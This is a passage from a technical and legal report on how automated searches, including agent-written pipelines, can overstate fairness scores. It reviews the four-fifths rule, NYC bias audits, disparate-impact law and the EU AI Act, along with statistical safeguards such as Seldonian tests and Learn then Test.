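*FairAgent* is closer to the lender's case because it tunes models for both accuracy and fairness. But there seems to be no published measurement of how often agents meet a numerical fairness limit on validation data and then break it on new people. We can't work this out from the MLE-bench results, because a loss of two or seven places in every hundred on a leaderboard can't be converted into a difference in approval rates.

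When an agent tests 100 programs on 300 applicants and picks the one that scores as fairest, that score tends to overstate the program's fairness. This is the winner's curse, and it affects random search too. It is still unknown how much the agent adds to this error when it is free to change the data split and the fairness metric, or how much it helps that the agent can read the purpose of the fairness limit.

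## What legal tests of fairness ask for

A lender or employer often adds a fairness check to its search because of a legal duty. Whether a misleading score causes legal trouble depends on what the law requires to be measured, on whose data and by whom.

| Rule | What it measures | Data | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring guidelines, with the four-fifths rule | ratio of selection rates | people who actually applied | employer, regulators, plaintiffs |
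| New York City's law on hiring tools | ratio of selection or scoring rates | past use of the tool, or test data | independent auditor |
| US disparate-impact law | gap between groups, and whether an equally good alternative has a smaller one | decisions already made | plaintiff and defendant |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | accuracy, robustness and possible bias | training, validation and test data | usually the provider itself |

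None of these rules sets a fairness limit ε that makes a pipeline lawful.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a hiring procedure that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, usually by showing that it relates to the job. The guidelines' test for such a disadvantage is the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum ratio of 0.80.

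Courts treat the ratio as a rule of thumb, as Black and colleagues point out, and a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically significant. Suppose an employer selects 50 per cent of 10,000 men and 45 per cent of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.90, but the gap is seven times its standard error, so the employer could still face a claim. If the employer instead selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80. A search that treats 0.80 as a hard constraint is therefore using a threshold that does little to determine legal liability in either case.

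The guidelines apply to a procedure in use, so the employer's hiring records would eventually expose a pipeline that had passed on the validation set only by luck. But the records would not expose a pipeline that met the ratio by selecting accurately among men and poorly among women. Such a pipeline could also avoid validation, because the guidelines require it only when selection rates differ.

The guidelines may not last much longer. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the federal law against employment discrimination. The office objects that the guidelines impose liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. The federal government's personnel office removed them from its own hiring regulations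 effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. NT Lakis expects the removal to have a limited effect on private employers.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII. Congress wrote liability for unequal effects into that law in 1991, and the Justice Department's reading of it does not bind courts.

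That reading could also put employers who run fairness-aware searches at risk. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even a race-neutral choice as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to change the racial balance. An employer whose search rejects accurate pipelines because of their racial gap might fit that description. The office relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 against a fire department that had discarded a promotion exam because white candidates did better. But the Court also said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. A pipeline search run before anyone applies seems closer to designing a test than to throwing out its results.

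Former leaders of the enforcement agencies reject the office's argument. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they say the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on unjustified unequal effects as compatible. They also criticise the office for relying on an opinion in *Ricci* that only one justice signed.

### New York City's bias audits

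New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an automated hiring tool audited for bias before they use it and to tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in it.

For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so an audit could reveal a disadvantage for Black women that separate checks by sex and by race would miss. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

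Using the median leaves room for metric gaming. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, the audit misses this disparity because it tests a cutoff the employer doesn't use. A search that optimised this ratio could produce such a tool, because the ratio reflects only whether each score is above the median, not how far above.

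An audit is more likely to detect statistical overfitting, provided it uses records of real candidates. If there are too few records for a meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, and the summary must explain where the data came from. The city's rules do not require the tool's developers to have kept those data out of their search. A vendor could therefore tune hundreds of configurations on a dataset and then supply the same dataset for the audit. The auditor would calculate the ratio correctly, but the winner's curse would still inflate it.

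The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.50 can publish it and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone sue under another law.

### Lending and the less discriminatory alternative

US law calls it *disparate impact* when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A case has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel sets out for employment:

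1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Lending cases have followed the same pattern. A rejected applicant could show that a credit model approves fewer women, and the lender could reply that the model predicts default. The applicant could then produce a model that predicts default equally well with a smaller gap in approvals. That model would be the less discriminatory alternative, and the lender could be liable for not using it.

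The case starts from the lender's actual decisions, so a small gap in validation is no defence if the gap in those decisions is large. But a plaintiff who can't show a disparity can't start a case. A lender that equalised approval rates by making bad loans to group B would probably never reach the later steps, when someone might ask whether the model was any good.

For most kinds of credit, federal regulators no longer accept this theory. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the regulation that implements it had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed that test in a final rule issued on 22 April 2026 and effective on 21 July. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the act "does not recognize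 disparate-impact liability". The bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule, according to a press release from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360 counted the suit as the second such challenge in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

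Mortgages are a partial exception, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015, and the CFPB cannot change that by amending its own regulation. So a bank might have to defend a search method against a disparate-impact claim if it uses the method for mortgages but not, under the CFPB's current reading, for car loans.

In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel would keep the third step but make it harder for plaintiffs, who would need evidence that their alternative works just as well, including on cost. The employer's burden at the second step would be light, because the office presumes that selection procedures are job-related and would reject only those with no plausible connection to the job.

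Even under this strict reading, a log from an automated search could greatly help a plaintiff. If it contains a pipeline that costs the same to run, predicts equally well and has a smaller gap, the plaintiff can point to a concrete alternative. The office itself reasons that refusing an alternative with no downside suggests a discriminatory motive. But the log shows measured gaps, and the pipeline that looks fairest may look that way by chance.

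### A perfect alternative that is useless

Laufer and colleagues show that comparing measured scores can be very misleading. According to their Proposition 1, if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has zero disparity on another.

The two datasets correspond to what a court would have. A lender's development data shows which past borrowers repaid. After a year of using the model, the lender also has data on, say, 5,000 new applicants, but it doesn't yet know whether most of them will repay, and it may never know for those it refused. A court might therefore measure accuracy on the old data and the selection-rate gap on the new data, since calculating the gap doesn't require repayment records.

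A plaintiff could then propose a rule that approves every past applicant who repaid, refuses every past applicant who defaulted, and approves all 5,000 new ones. This rule makes no mistakes on the old data and has no gap on the new data, but it is useless because it amounts to two lists of names and provides no sensible way to assess the next applicant.

No court would accept such a list, but Laufer and colleagues explain that no clear line separates it from ordinary machine learning. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar person in its training data, also predicts that data perfectly, and a large enough neural network can do so too. Any legal definition that relies only on scores from existing datasets has the same weakness.

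They therefore propose judging an alternative by its *projected* performance. A model would count as less discriminatory if a court could reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with a significantly smaller selection-rate gap. What a court can reasonably expect depends partly on the model's complexity. If the lender used a simple logistic regression because it had little data, and the plaintiff offers a complex neural network that scores better on all the available data, the court should ask whether those scores would hold for future applicants.

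Measured performance is a less reliable guide for comparing models of the same type if one side has tried many models and picked the best. Laufer and colleagues think it is usually adequate for such comparisons, but a plaintiff could retrain the lender's own type of model 100 times and present the version with the smallest gap. By the earlier calculation, only about a fifth of the apparent improvement might be real on a dataset the size of German Credit. The court would need to know how many models the plaintiff had tried, as well as how complex the chosen one was.

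Laufer and colleagues also argue that a court has no held-out data, since the plaintiff may have used everything available. This is true when the plaintiff first presents the model, but the court could then freeze the model and measure its selection-rate gap on people who apply over the following months. Checking its accuracy would take longer, because that requires knowing whether borrowers repay.

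The choice of data also affects who gets the blame. Suppose two models look equally fair during development and the lender picks one. A year later, the other turns out to have a smaller gap among real applicants, which the lender could not have known. Laufer and colleagues would judge the lender's past conduct on the data it had before deployment, but they see a case for using all the data to decide which model it should use from now on. They leave it to courts to resolve this conflict.

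### Data and accuracy duties in the EU

The EU AI Act classes software for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. It regulates how providers build, test and document these systems, but sets no maximum gap between groups.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system will be used. As far as the system's purpose requires, they must also reflect the place and setting where it will be used. A lender that trained and tested a model only on people in one region would have trouble justifying its use in a very different region.

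The act distinguishes two kinds of data that some of the research described above mixed up. Validation data are used to evaluate a system and tune its settings, while test data are used for an *independent* evaluation before the system goes on the market. A provider that reported only the score its search had optimised would not have done this independent evaluation. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which should make it harder to choose a convenient fairness measure after seeing the results.

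A breach may go unnoticed, because providers of lending and hiring systems generally assess their own compliance. They must keep technical documentation, including test reports and the measures used for potentially discriminatory impacts, and authorities can ask to see it. An inspector who compared the search log with the test report could find that the search and the test used the same people's data. But a well-documented pipeline that closes the gap between groups by levelling down might satisfy all these duties.

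The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider relying on a later date should confirm it in the amended text in the EU's Official Journal.

### Robust accuracy, but robust fairness?

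Black and colleagues claimed in 2024 that regulation calls for robust performance but rarely for robust fairness. They examined US policy documents, including President Biden's executive order on AI and the risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order called for robust and repeatable evaluations, mainly for safety. NIST defined robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances and did not link it to discrimination. Some documents called for repeated bias testing after deployment but gave little detail on how to do it.

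Part of that evidence is now out of date because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. NIST's framework was always voluntary. Among the binding rules described here, New York City's fits the claim fairly well. It requires yearly audits, which would catch some changes over time, but it doesn't require confidence intervals or a record of how many models the developers tried.

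The EU AI Act's rules on representative data and independent testing cover bias as well as accuracy. However, Article 15, which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not equal treatment of groups. A provider must state its system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The Act therefore does not require providers to show that a small gap between groups stays small for new people, which is the most important thing to show after a search.

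Discrimination law has long held plaintiffs to a standard of statistical evidence. Courts usually expect the disparity they allege to be statistically significant, though the Supreme Court has declined to fix a threshold. Black and colleagues argue that firms claiming to be fair should have to meet a comparable standard.

The difference is large for a small lender, whose data can be too weak either to prove discrimination or to rule it out. With 207 men and 93 women, the gap had a standard error of 0.058. A plaintiff who measured a gap of 0.10 would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of two, and might lose. A lender that measured a gap of 0.03 could report that it met a limit of 0.05, although its 95 per cent interval would run from −0.08 to 0.14.

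Black and colleagues make four proposals:

- **Equal rigour.** Firms should use cross-validation and confidence intervals for fairness as they do for accuracy.
- **Tests for customers.** Vendors should provide simple software with which their customers can measure fairness on their own data.
- **Records and advance plans.** Firms should document every analysis they ran before choosing a model, and register their fairness tests beforehand.
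- **Stress tests.** A regulator should run the model on a hypothetical population that the firm hasn't seen.

The records would help most after an automated search, because a court or regulator can't correct for the winner's curse without knowing how many configurations the search tried. They also take little work to keep, since the software already produces a log. Cross-validation helps less, because a search can also choose a configuration for its cross-validated gap.

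Stress tests would prevent a firm from tuning its model to the test population, at least the first time. Black and colleagues acknowledge that models can overfit even to a hidden test set, and suggest replacing it regularly or using several. Hypothetical applicants also never repay or default, so unless the regulator invents outcomes for them, it can measure approval rates but not whether the approvals were sensible. A model that approves bad loans to close a gap in approval rates would therefore pass.

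### Can the law require a search?

Before the recent changes, several federal and state regulators told firms to look for less discriminatory models while developing their algorithms. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that firms, rather than plaintiffs, should carry out a reasonable search for such models. Firms have the data and the software, while a plaintiff may get access to them only through a lawsuit.

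The main objection to requiring a search for fairer models is that the search has no clear stopping point, because a plaintiff with more computing power might always find a fairer one later. Laufer and colleagues partly concede this, since they prove that finding the least discriminatory model is intractable in general.

They reply that the law needn't require the *least* discriminatory model. If an alternative counts only when it reduces the gap by some minimum amount, a firm that gets close enough to the best possible result is safe. Suppose the minimum is one percentage point, the lender's gap is 4.0 points and the smallest possible gap at the same accuracy is 3.3. No plaintiff could then produce a qualifying alternative, because the largest possible reduction is 0.7 points. Finding a model this close to the best is computationally feasible.

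That answers the objection about computing time better than the one about uncertainty. The proof assumes that the firm knows the whole population, but a real lender has only a sample and can't be sure how close it is to 3.3. The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues helps somewhat, but it became unreliable on some datasets when the gaps were only measured.

A duty to find the fairest model is unworkable because, with only a few hundred applicants, which model looks fairest changes with the sample. A duty to run a search of reasonable size, keep the log and adopt a clearly better alternative is practical for the small tabular models used in most of these experiments, since retraining them takes little compute, but it would be a heavier burden for large neural networks. US federal agencies are moving away from any such duty, and under the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, the plaintiff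 would have to find the alternative and prove it works.

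## Safeguards that keep a check valid after a search

A lender can find out whether its chosen pipeline meets the fairness limit by testing it on people whose data played no part in the search. A log of how many pipelines the lender tried doesn't show this. Other safeguards certify several pipelines at once, limit how much information each score gives the search, or make the scores less noisy. These safeguards all address statistical overfitting, but they don't stop metric gaming.

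### One final test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, a limit on it, and the largest acceptable probability δ of getting a model that breaks the limit. The algorithm then works in three steps:

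1. **Split.** Divide the data into D₁ and D₂. Their regression example puts 20 per cent in D₁ and 80 per cent in D₂.
2. **Candidate selection.** Using only D₁, find the most accurate model that seems likely to pass step 3.
3. **Safety test.** Using only D₂, calculate an upper confidence bound on the undesirable behaviour. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

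Any search can serve as step 2. The lender could run FairBO for 500 configurations on D₁, or let a language-model agent write the pipelines. The safety test would need no correction for the number of pipelines tried, because only one finalist is tested.

Overfitting during the search is still a problem, but it causes refusals instead of false passes. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) both warn that repeated comparisons on D₁ make candidate selection overestimate the chance that its choice will pass, so both widen the confidence interval in step 2. Thomas and colleagues also widen it, doubling the margin in the version that uses a t-test.

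The guarantee is that, across many repetitions with fresh data, at most a share δ of all runs return a model that breaks the limit. The share among models that pass can be much higher. Suppose 100 lenders each test a pipeline whose true gap is just above the limit of 0.05, with δ = 0.05. About five will pass, and all of them will break the limit. The guarantee also assumes that future applicants come from the same population as D₂, so it wouldn't cover a move from California to Tennessee.

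A lender that fails the test will be tempted to search again and retest on the same D₂. If it tests ten pipelines that are just over the limit, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The lender needs new data for each attempt, or a stricter test that allows for several attempts.

Thomas and colleagues used entrance exam results from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether each student's grade average would exceed 3.0. They tested five definitions of fairness, with 250 trials at each amount of training data. Only the Seldonian algorithms and their approximate versions reliably enforced all five without a significant loss of accuracy. Fairlearn and another fairness method each exceeded the limit on unfairness under at least one definition.

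A refusal causes little trouble if the lender has an older pipeline to fall back on. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work where a new decision rule is unavoidable. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an alternative that filters the outputs of an otherwise unsafe model so that it can still be used. Its guarantee limits the expected risk, whereas a Seldonian test limits the probability of returning an unacceptable model.

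### The number of people needed

Suppose the lender's finalist approves about 70 per cent of each group and has a measured gap of 0.02 on D₂. To be 95 per cent confident that the true gap is below 0.05, the lender needs the measured gap to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit. With n people in each group, this means

0.05 − 0.02 ≥ 1.645 · √(2 · 0.7 · 0.3 / n)

which gives n ≈ 1,260. Thomas and colleagues divide δ between the two directions in which a gap can occur, and this would raise the number to about 1,790. With 1,260 per group and an 80 per cent share for the safety test, the lender would need 3,150 people in total, leaving only 630 for training and searching.

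Even then, if the pipeline's true gap is 0.02, it will fail about half of such tests because its measured gap will be above 0.02. The lender needs about 2,890 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

The German Credit dataset is too small for this limit. Even if the lender tested on all 1,000 people and measured a gap of zero, the upper bound would be 0.052.

These figures rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it, and Thomas and colleagues apply the inequality to pairs made up of one person from each group. Certifying the same gap of 0.02 would then take about 6,660 pairs. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on approximations "quasi-Seldonian" and consider them a practical compromise, because the strict versions can require more data than anyone has.

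### Certifying several pipelines at once

If the lender tests only one finalist and it fails, the lender may have to start again. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test many candidates on the same data. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that it breaks the limit, so a small p-value is evidence that it meets the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the candidates that the method certifies meet the limit. The lender can then choose any of them, even by comparing their accuracy on the same data, without weakening the fairness guarantee. The chosen pipeline's score may still overstate its accuracy.

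The simplest version uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. *Fixed sequence testing* avoids this division. The lender lists the candidates in order, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The order must not depend on the test data.

Suppose the lender tests five pipelines on 2,000 people per group, in order of the gaps the search measured on other data. The limit on the gap is 0.05, and each pipeline approves about 70 per cent of people.

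| Pipeline, in test order | Accuracy | Gap on test data | p-value | Bonferroni (p ≤ 0.01) | Fixed sequence (p ≤ 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.0% | 0.010 | 0.003 | certified | certified |
| B | 74.8% | 0.018 | 0.014 | no | certified |
| C | 75.3% | 0.022 | 0.027 | no | certified |
| D | 75.9% | 0.035 | 0.150 | no | no, stop |
| E | 76.2% | 0.015 | 0.008 | certified | not tested |

Here Bonferroni gives the better result because it certifies E, the most accurate pipeline. But if these were the first five of 100 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0005 and none of the five would pass, while fixed sequence testing would still certify A, B and C. Angelopoulos and colleagues found fixed sequence testing much more powerful than Bonferroni in their experiments.

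The next table gives the number of people needed per group to certify a gap below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

| Measured gap | One candidate | 100 candidates with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 455 | 1,820 |
| 0.02 | 1,260 | 5,050 |
| 0.04 | 11,360 | 45,480 |

Testing 100 candidates instead of one quadruples the number of people needed for certification, while a measured gap of 0.04 instead of 0.02 multiplies it by nine. Searches for accuracy tend to end close to the limit, where certification requires the most people, so the lender would do better to search with a stricter limit, such as 0.02, and then certify against 0.05.

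*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) combines fixed sequence testing with a search. The method uses one part of the held-out data to find the Pareto front and sort its configurations from most to least likely to pass, then tests them in that order on the other part. This avoids testing configurations that are clearly worse than others. The method returns nothing if no configuration passes.

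*Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* narrows the search further, to the part of the front where candidates are likely to pass and still perform well. The method computes this region from the limits, the confidence level and the amount of data. In the paper's main fairness example, it certifies a limit on overall prediction error and treats the selection-rate gap only as an objective to minimize. A lender with a legal or policy limit on the gap would have to certify that limit and minimize the error instead.

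Adaptive Learn then Test collects evidence in rounds and drops weak candidates early, which helps when each measurement is expensive. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the test statistic, the *e-value*, as a gambler's winnings. The gambler bets against the claim that a pipeline breaks the limit, at odds that wouldn't make money on average if the claim were true. Turning 1 dollar into 20 is evidence against the claim at the 5 per cent level. The lender may check the winnings after every round and stop at any time.

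*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* also covers a looser standard, the *false discovery rate*, which caps the expected share of certified pipelines that break the limit. This is risky for a lender that will use only one pipeline. If one of 20 certified pipelines breaks the limit and less fair pipelines tend to be more accurate, the lender may pick that one for its accuracy. The stricter guarantee, which covers every certified pipeline at once, suits this case better.

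### Test data that answer only some questions

Some organisations need to reuse the same test data. For example, a regulator with a hidden test population may receive new versions of a model every month. Each answer it gives reveals something about the people in the data, so the regulator can try to reveal less.

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues designed, compares a score on the training data with the same score on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, so the developer learns very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. When B reaches zero, it returns no more scores.

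The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the answers. With n people in the holdout and a noise level of σ, changing one record changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most

e^(2B/(σn))

With 10,000 people, a budget of 10 and noise of 0.02, the factor is 1.11, so the answers depend very little on any individual. With 300 people it is 28, which offers almost no protection. Lowering it to 1.11 would take noise of about 0.67, far too much to check a gap of 0.05. The mechanism can also run out of budget. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

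The Ladder needs no such noise. It reports a new score only when that score clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt proved that its leaderboard stays accurate even when each submission depends on earlier results, and tested it on real submissions to a Kaggle competition. But it also needs a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that keeping the error within ε takes on the order of M/ε³ people, where M is the number of accounts making submissions. For one account and an error of 0.03, that is about 37,000 people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A lender that opened ten accounts, or ran ten separate searches, would need ten times as many.

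Both mechanisms also withhold information that a search could use. The Ladder, for example, would give FairBO's surrogate models very few scores to train on. For a lender that wants to check one pipeline against one limit, a final test is simpler and needs less data.

### A separate dataset for the constraint

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes a training method meant to make fairness constraints hold better on new people, whereas the methods above judge a pipeline after the search. The method treats training as a game between two players. One adjusts the model to reduce a penalised error on the training data, and the other uses a separate validation set to set the penalty for each constraint. If the model breaks a limit on the validation data, the penalty rises, even if the model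 looks fair on the training data.

In theory, the difference between the constraint violation measured on the validation set and the true violation then depends on the number of constraints and the size of the validation set, but not on the complexity of the model. A large neural network could fit its training data perfectly without making the fairness measured on the validation set less reliable. The proofs require strong assumptions, which the simpler algorithms in the experiments don't satisfy.

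The table compares training on two separate halves of the data with using all the data for both purposes. A violation is the amount by which a model misses its worst constraint on test data, so a negative number means the model more than meets every constraint. All figures are averages of 100 runs.

| Dataset | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
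|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business records | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Using separate data reduced the violations on three of the four datasets but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Part of this increase probably comes from fitting the model to only half the data. On Adult and COMPAS the average violation was still above zero, so at least some runs broke a limit.

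A pipeline search already measures fairness on separate validation data, so it has much of this protection. But Cotter and colleagues use the validation set to adjust only a few penalties, while a search may use it to choose among hundreds of configurations. They acknowledge that a validation set used this way can be overfitted, so the selected configuration still needs a final test.

### Cheaper ways to reduce overfitting

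A lender with little data may not have enough to hold some out for a final test, but it can still make its validation scores more reliable. Schneider and colleagues, who found severe overtuning in about 10 per cent of runs, also measured several ways to reduce it. They scored models on accuracy, log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), so the results may not apply equally to fairness gaps.

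Repeated cross-validation helped most and also reduced meta-overfitting, the difference between the winner's validation and test errors. The values in the table come from a statistical model fitted to all the runs and are estimates for a simple linear model scored by accuracy on 500 rows.

| How the search scores each configuration | Models trained | Odds of overtuning, compared with one holdout | Meta-overfitting, percentage points |
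|---|---|---|---|
| One holdout set | 1 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Five random holdout sets | 5 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, five times | 25 | 0.62 | 0.2 |

The last column matters most to a lender with a fixed limit. The best option takes more computation because it requires training 25 models per configuration.

Cross-validation also gives a more precise estimate of a fairness gap because it scores everyone in the data once. On German Credit, the estimate would depend on 310 women instead of the 93 in a 30 per cent validation set, and its standard error would fall from 0.058 to roughly 0.032. Repeating the cross-validation averages out the effect of how the data were divided, but it adds no more women, so it can't correct an unrepresentative sample.

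**Reshuffling** gives each configuration a new random split. Across all settings, it slightly increased overtuning. With a single holdout set and AUC as the score, it reduced the odds of overtuning by 23 per cent and led to better final configurations, but raised meta-overfitting by 5.5 points. Meta-overfitting probably rose because configurations scored on different splits no longer share sampling error, so each gets its own chance of a lucky draw. By the formula for the winner's curse, this increases the bias of the best score. Reshuffling may therefore suit a lender that wants the most accurate pipeline, but not one that relies on the validation score to check a limit.

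**Early stopping** ends the search when further gains look small compared with the noise. Unlike the stopping rule for retraining, it aims to prevent overfitting. Schneider and colleagues tested it with the Bayesian optimiser HEBO and five-fold cross-validation. When overtuning occurred, early stopping reduced it by about 24 per cent, which they consider modest. Cross-validation had already removed much of the problem, and stopping too soon can miss a better configuration.

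Choosing the winner on **an extra selection set** can produce worse final models because it leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues report that this happened when Lévesque (2018) tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets. Choosing the winner by the surrogate's prediction instead of its raw score takes no data from the search and could improve results further.

Lévesque's result doesn't count against a final test, which has a different purpose. A selection set holds back data in the hope of finding a better model. A final test also holds back data and may leave the lender with a less accurate pipeline, but it caps the chance of accepting a pipeline that breaks the limit.

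### What works against metric gaming

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't address "undesirable behavior that the user never considered". A strict test can even favour a useless pipeline. If a pipeline refuses everyone, its measured gap is zero with no variance, so a t-test gives an upper bound of zero however few people are in the data. On German Credit, a pipeline that refuses everyone would pass at a limit of 0.05, while one that approves 70 per cent of applicants could not be certified.

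Requiring minimum outcomes for each group rules out such pipelines. The next table applies three checks to the 200 applicants in the opening example: a selection-rate gap of at most 0.05, a true-positive rate of at least 0.75 in each group, and a false-positive rate of at most 0.35 in each group.

| Pipeline | Gap | True-positive rates, A and B | False-positive rates, A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
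| Original | 0.18 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.30, 0.20 | fails on gap |
| Adds 18 bad loans in group B | 0 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.30, 0.50 | fails on false positives |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | fails on true positives |
| Approves everyone | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | fails on false positives |
| Adds the 10 remaining good loans and 8 bad ones in group B | 0 | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.30, 0.33 | passes |

Only the last pipeline passes all three checks. It is also the only one with a gap of zero that gives more creditworthy people a loan without approving everyone. The checks still can't detect bias in the labels.

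Checking a minimum rate also requires test data. If the lender measures a true-positive rate of 0.85 and wants 95 per cent confidence that the actual rate is above 0.80, it needs about 140 people who would repay in each group. In group B, where 40 per cent would repay, that means about 345 applicants. Minimum rates can also be hard to meet for many groups at once. Cotter and colleagues' business-records task required the model to find at least 95 per cent of matching records in each of 16 countries, among other constraints. This was the only dataset where separate data didn't help, and the models' largest constraint violation was about seven percentage points.

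Adding subgroup audits, such as a separate check for Black women, affects the statistics differently from adding candidates. Testing more candidates creates more chances for a false pass, so the lender needs a correction. If one pipeline must pass every check, extra checks create no more chances for a false pass. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use the largest p-value among the required limits. Extra checks do make false failures more likely. An acceptable pipeline with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of six independent subgroup tests has only a 26 per cent chance of passing them all.

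The lender should also specify the metric before the search starts, including the groups to compare, the people to exclude, the limit, the confidence level and the number of attempts. Otherwise it could calculate many gaps on D₂, as in a multiverse analysis, and report only one that passes. But a metric chosen in advance can still be poor. If someone later finds a loophole in it, the lender should change the plan openly and test the new metric on new people.

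An auditor outside the search can enforce these rules by keeping D₂, calculating the scores from the pipeline's decisions, returning only a pass or a fail, and counting the attempts. If the plan allows five attempts, the auditor can test each at δ/5. These controls prevent the lender from tuning its pipeline to the test data, but an auditor who measures only the gap that the search optimised will still miss metric gaming.

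The auditor therefore needs other evidence. Some of it is easy to get once the pipeline is in use, because the lender eventually learns whether approved borrowers repay. In the pipeline with 18 extra bad loans, half of group B's loans would default, compared with a fifth of group A's. Levelling down would show up sooner, because group A's approval rate would be lower than under the old pipeline. If the lender then adds these figures to the score for its next search, the auditor will need to check something else as well.
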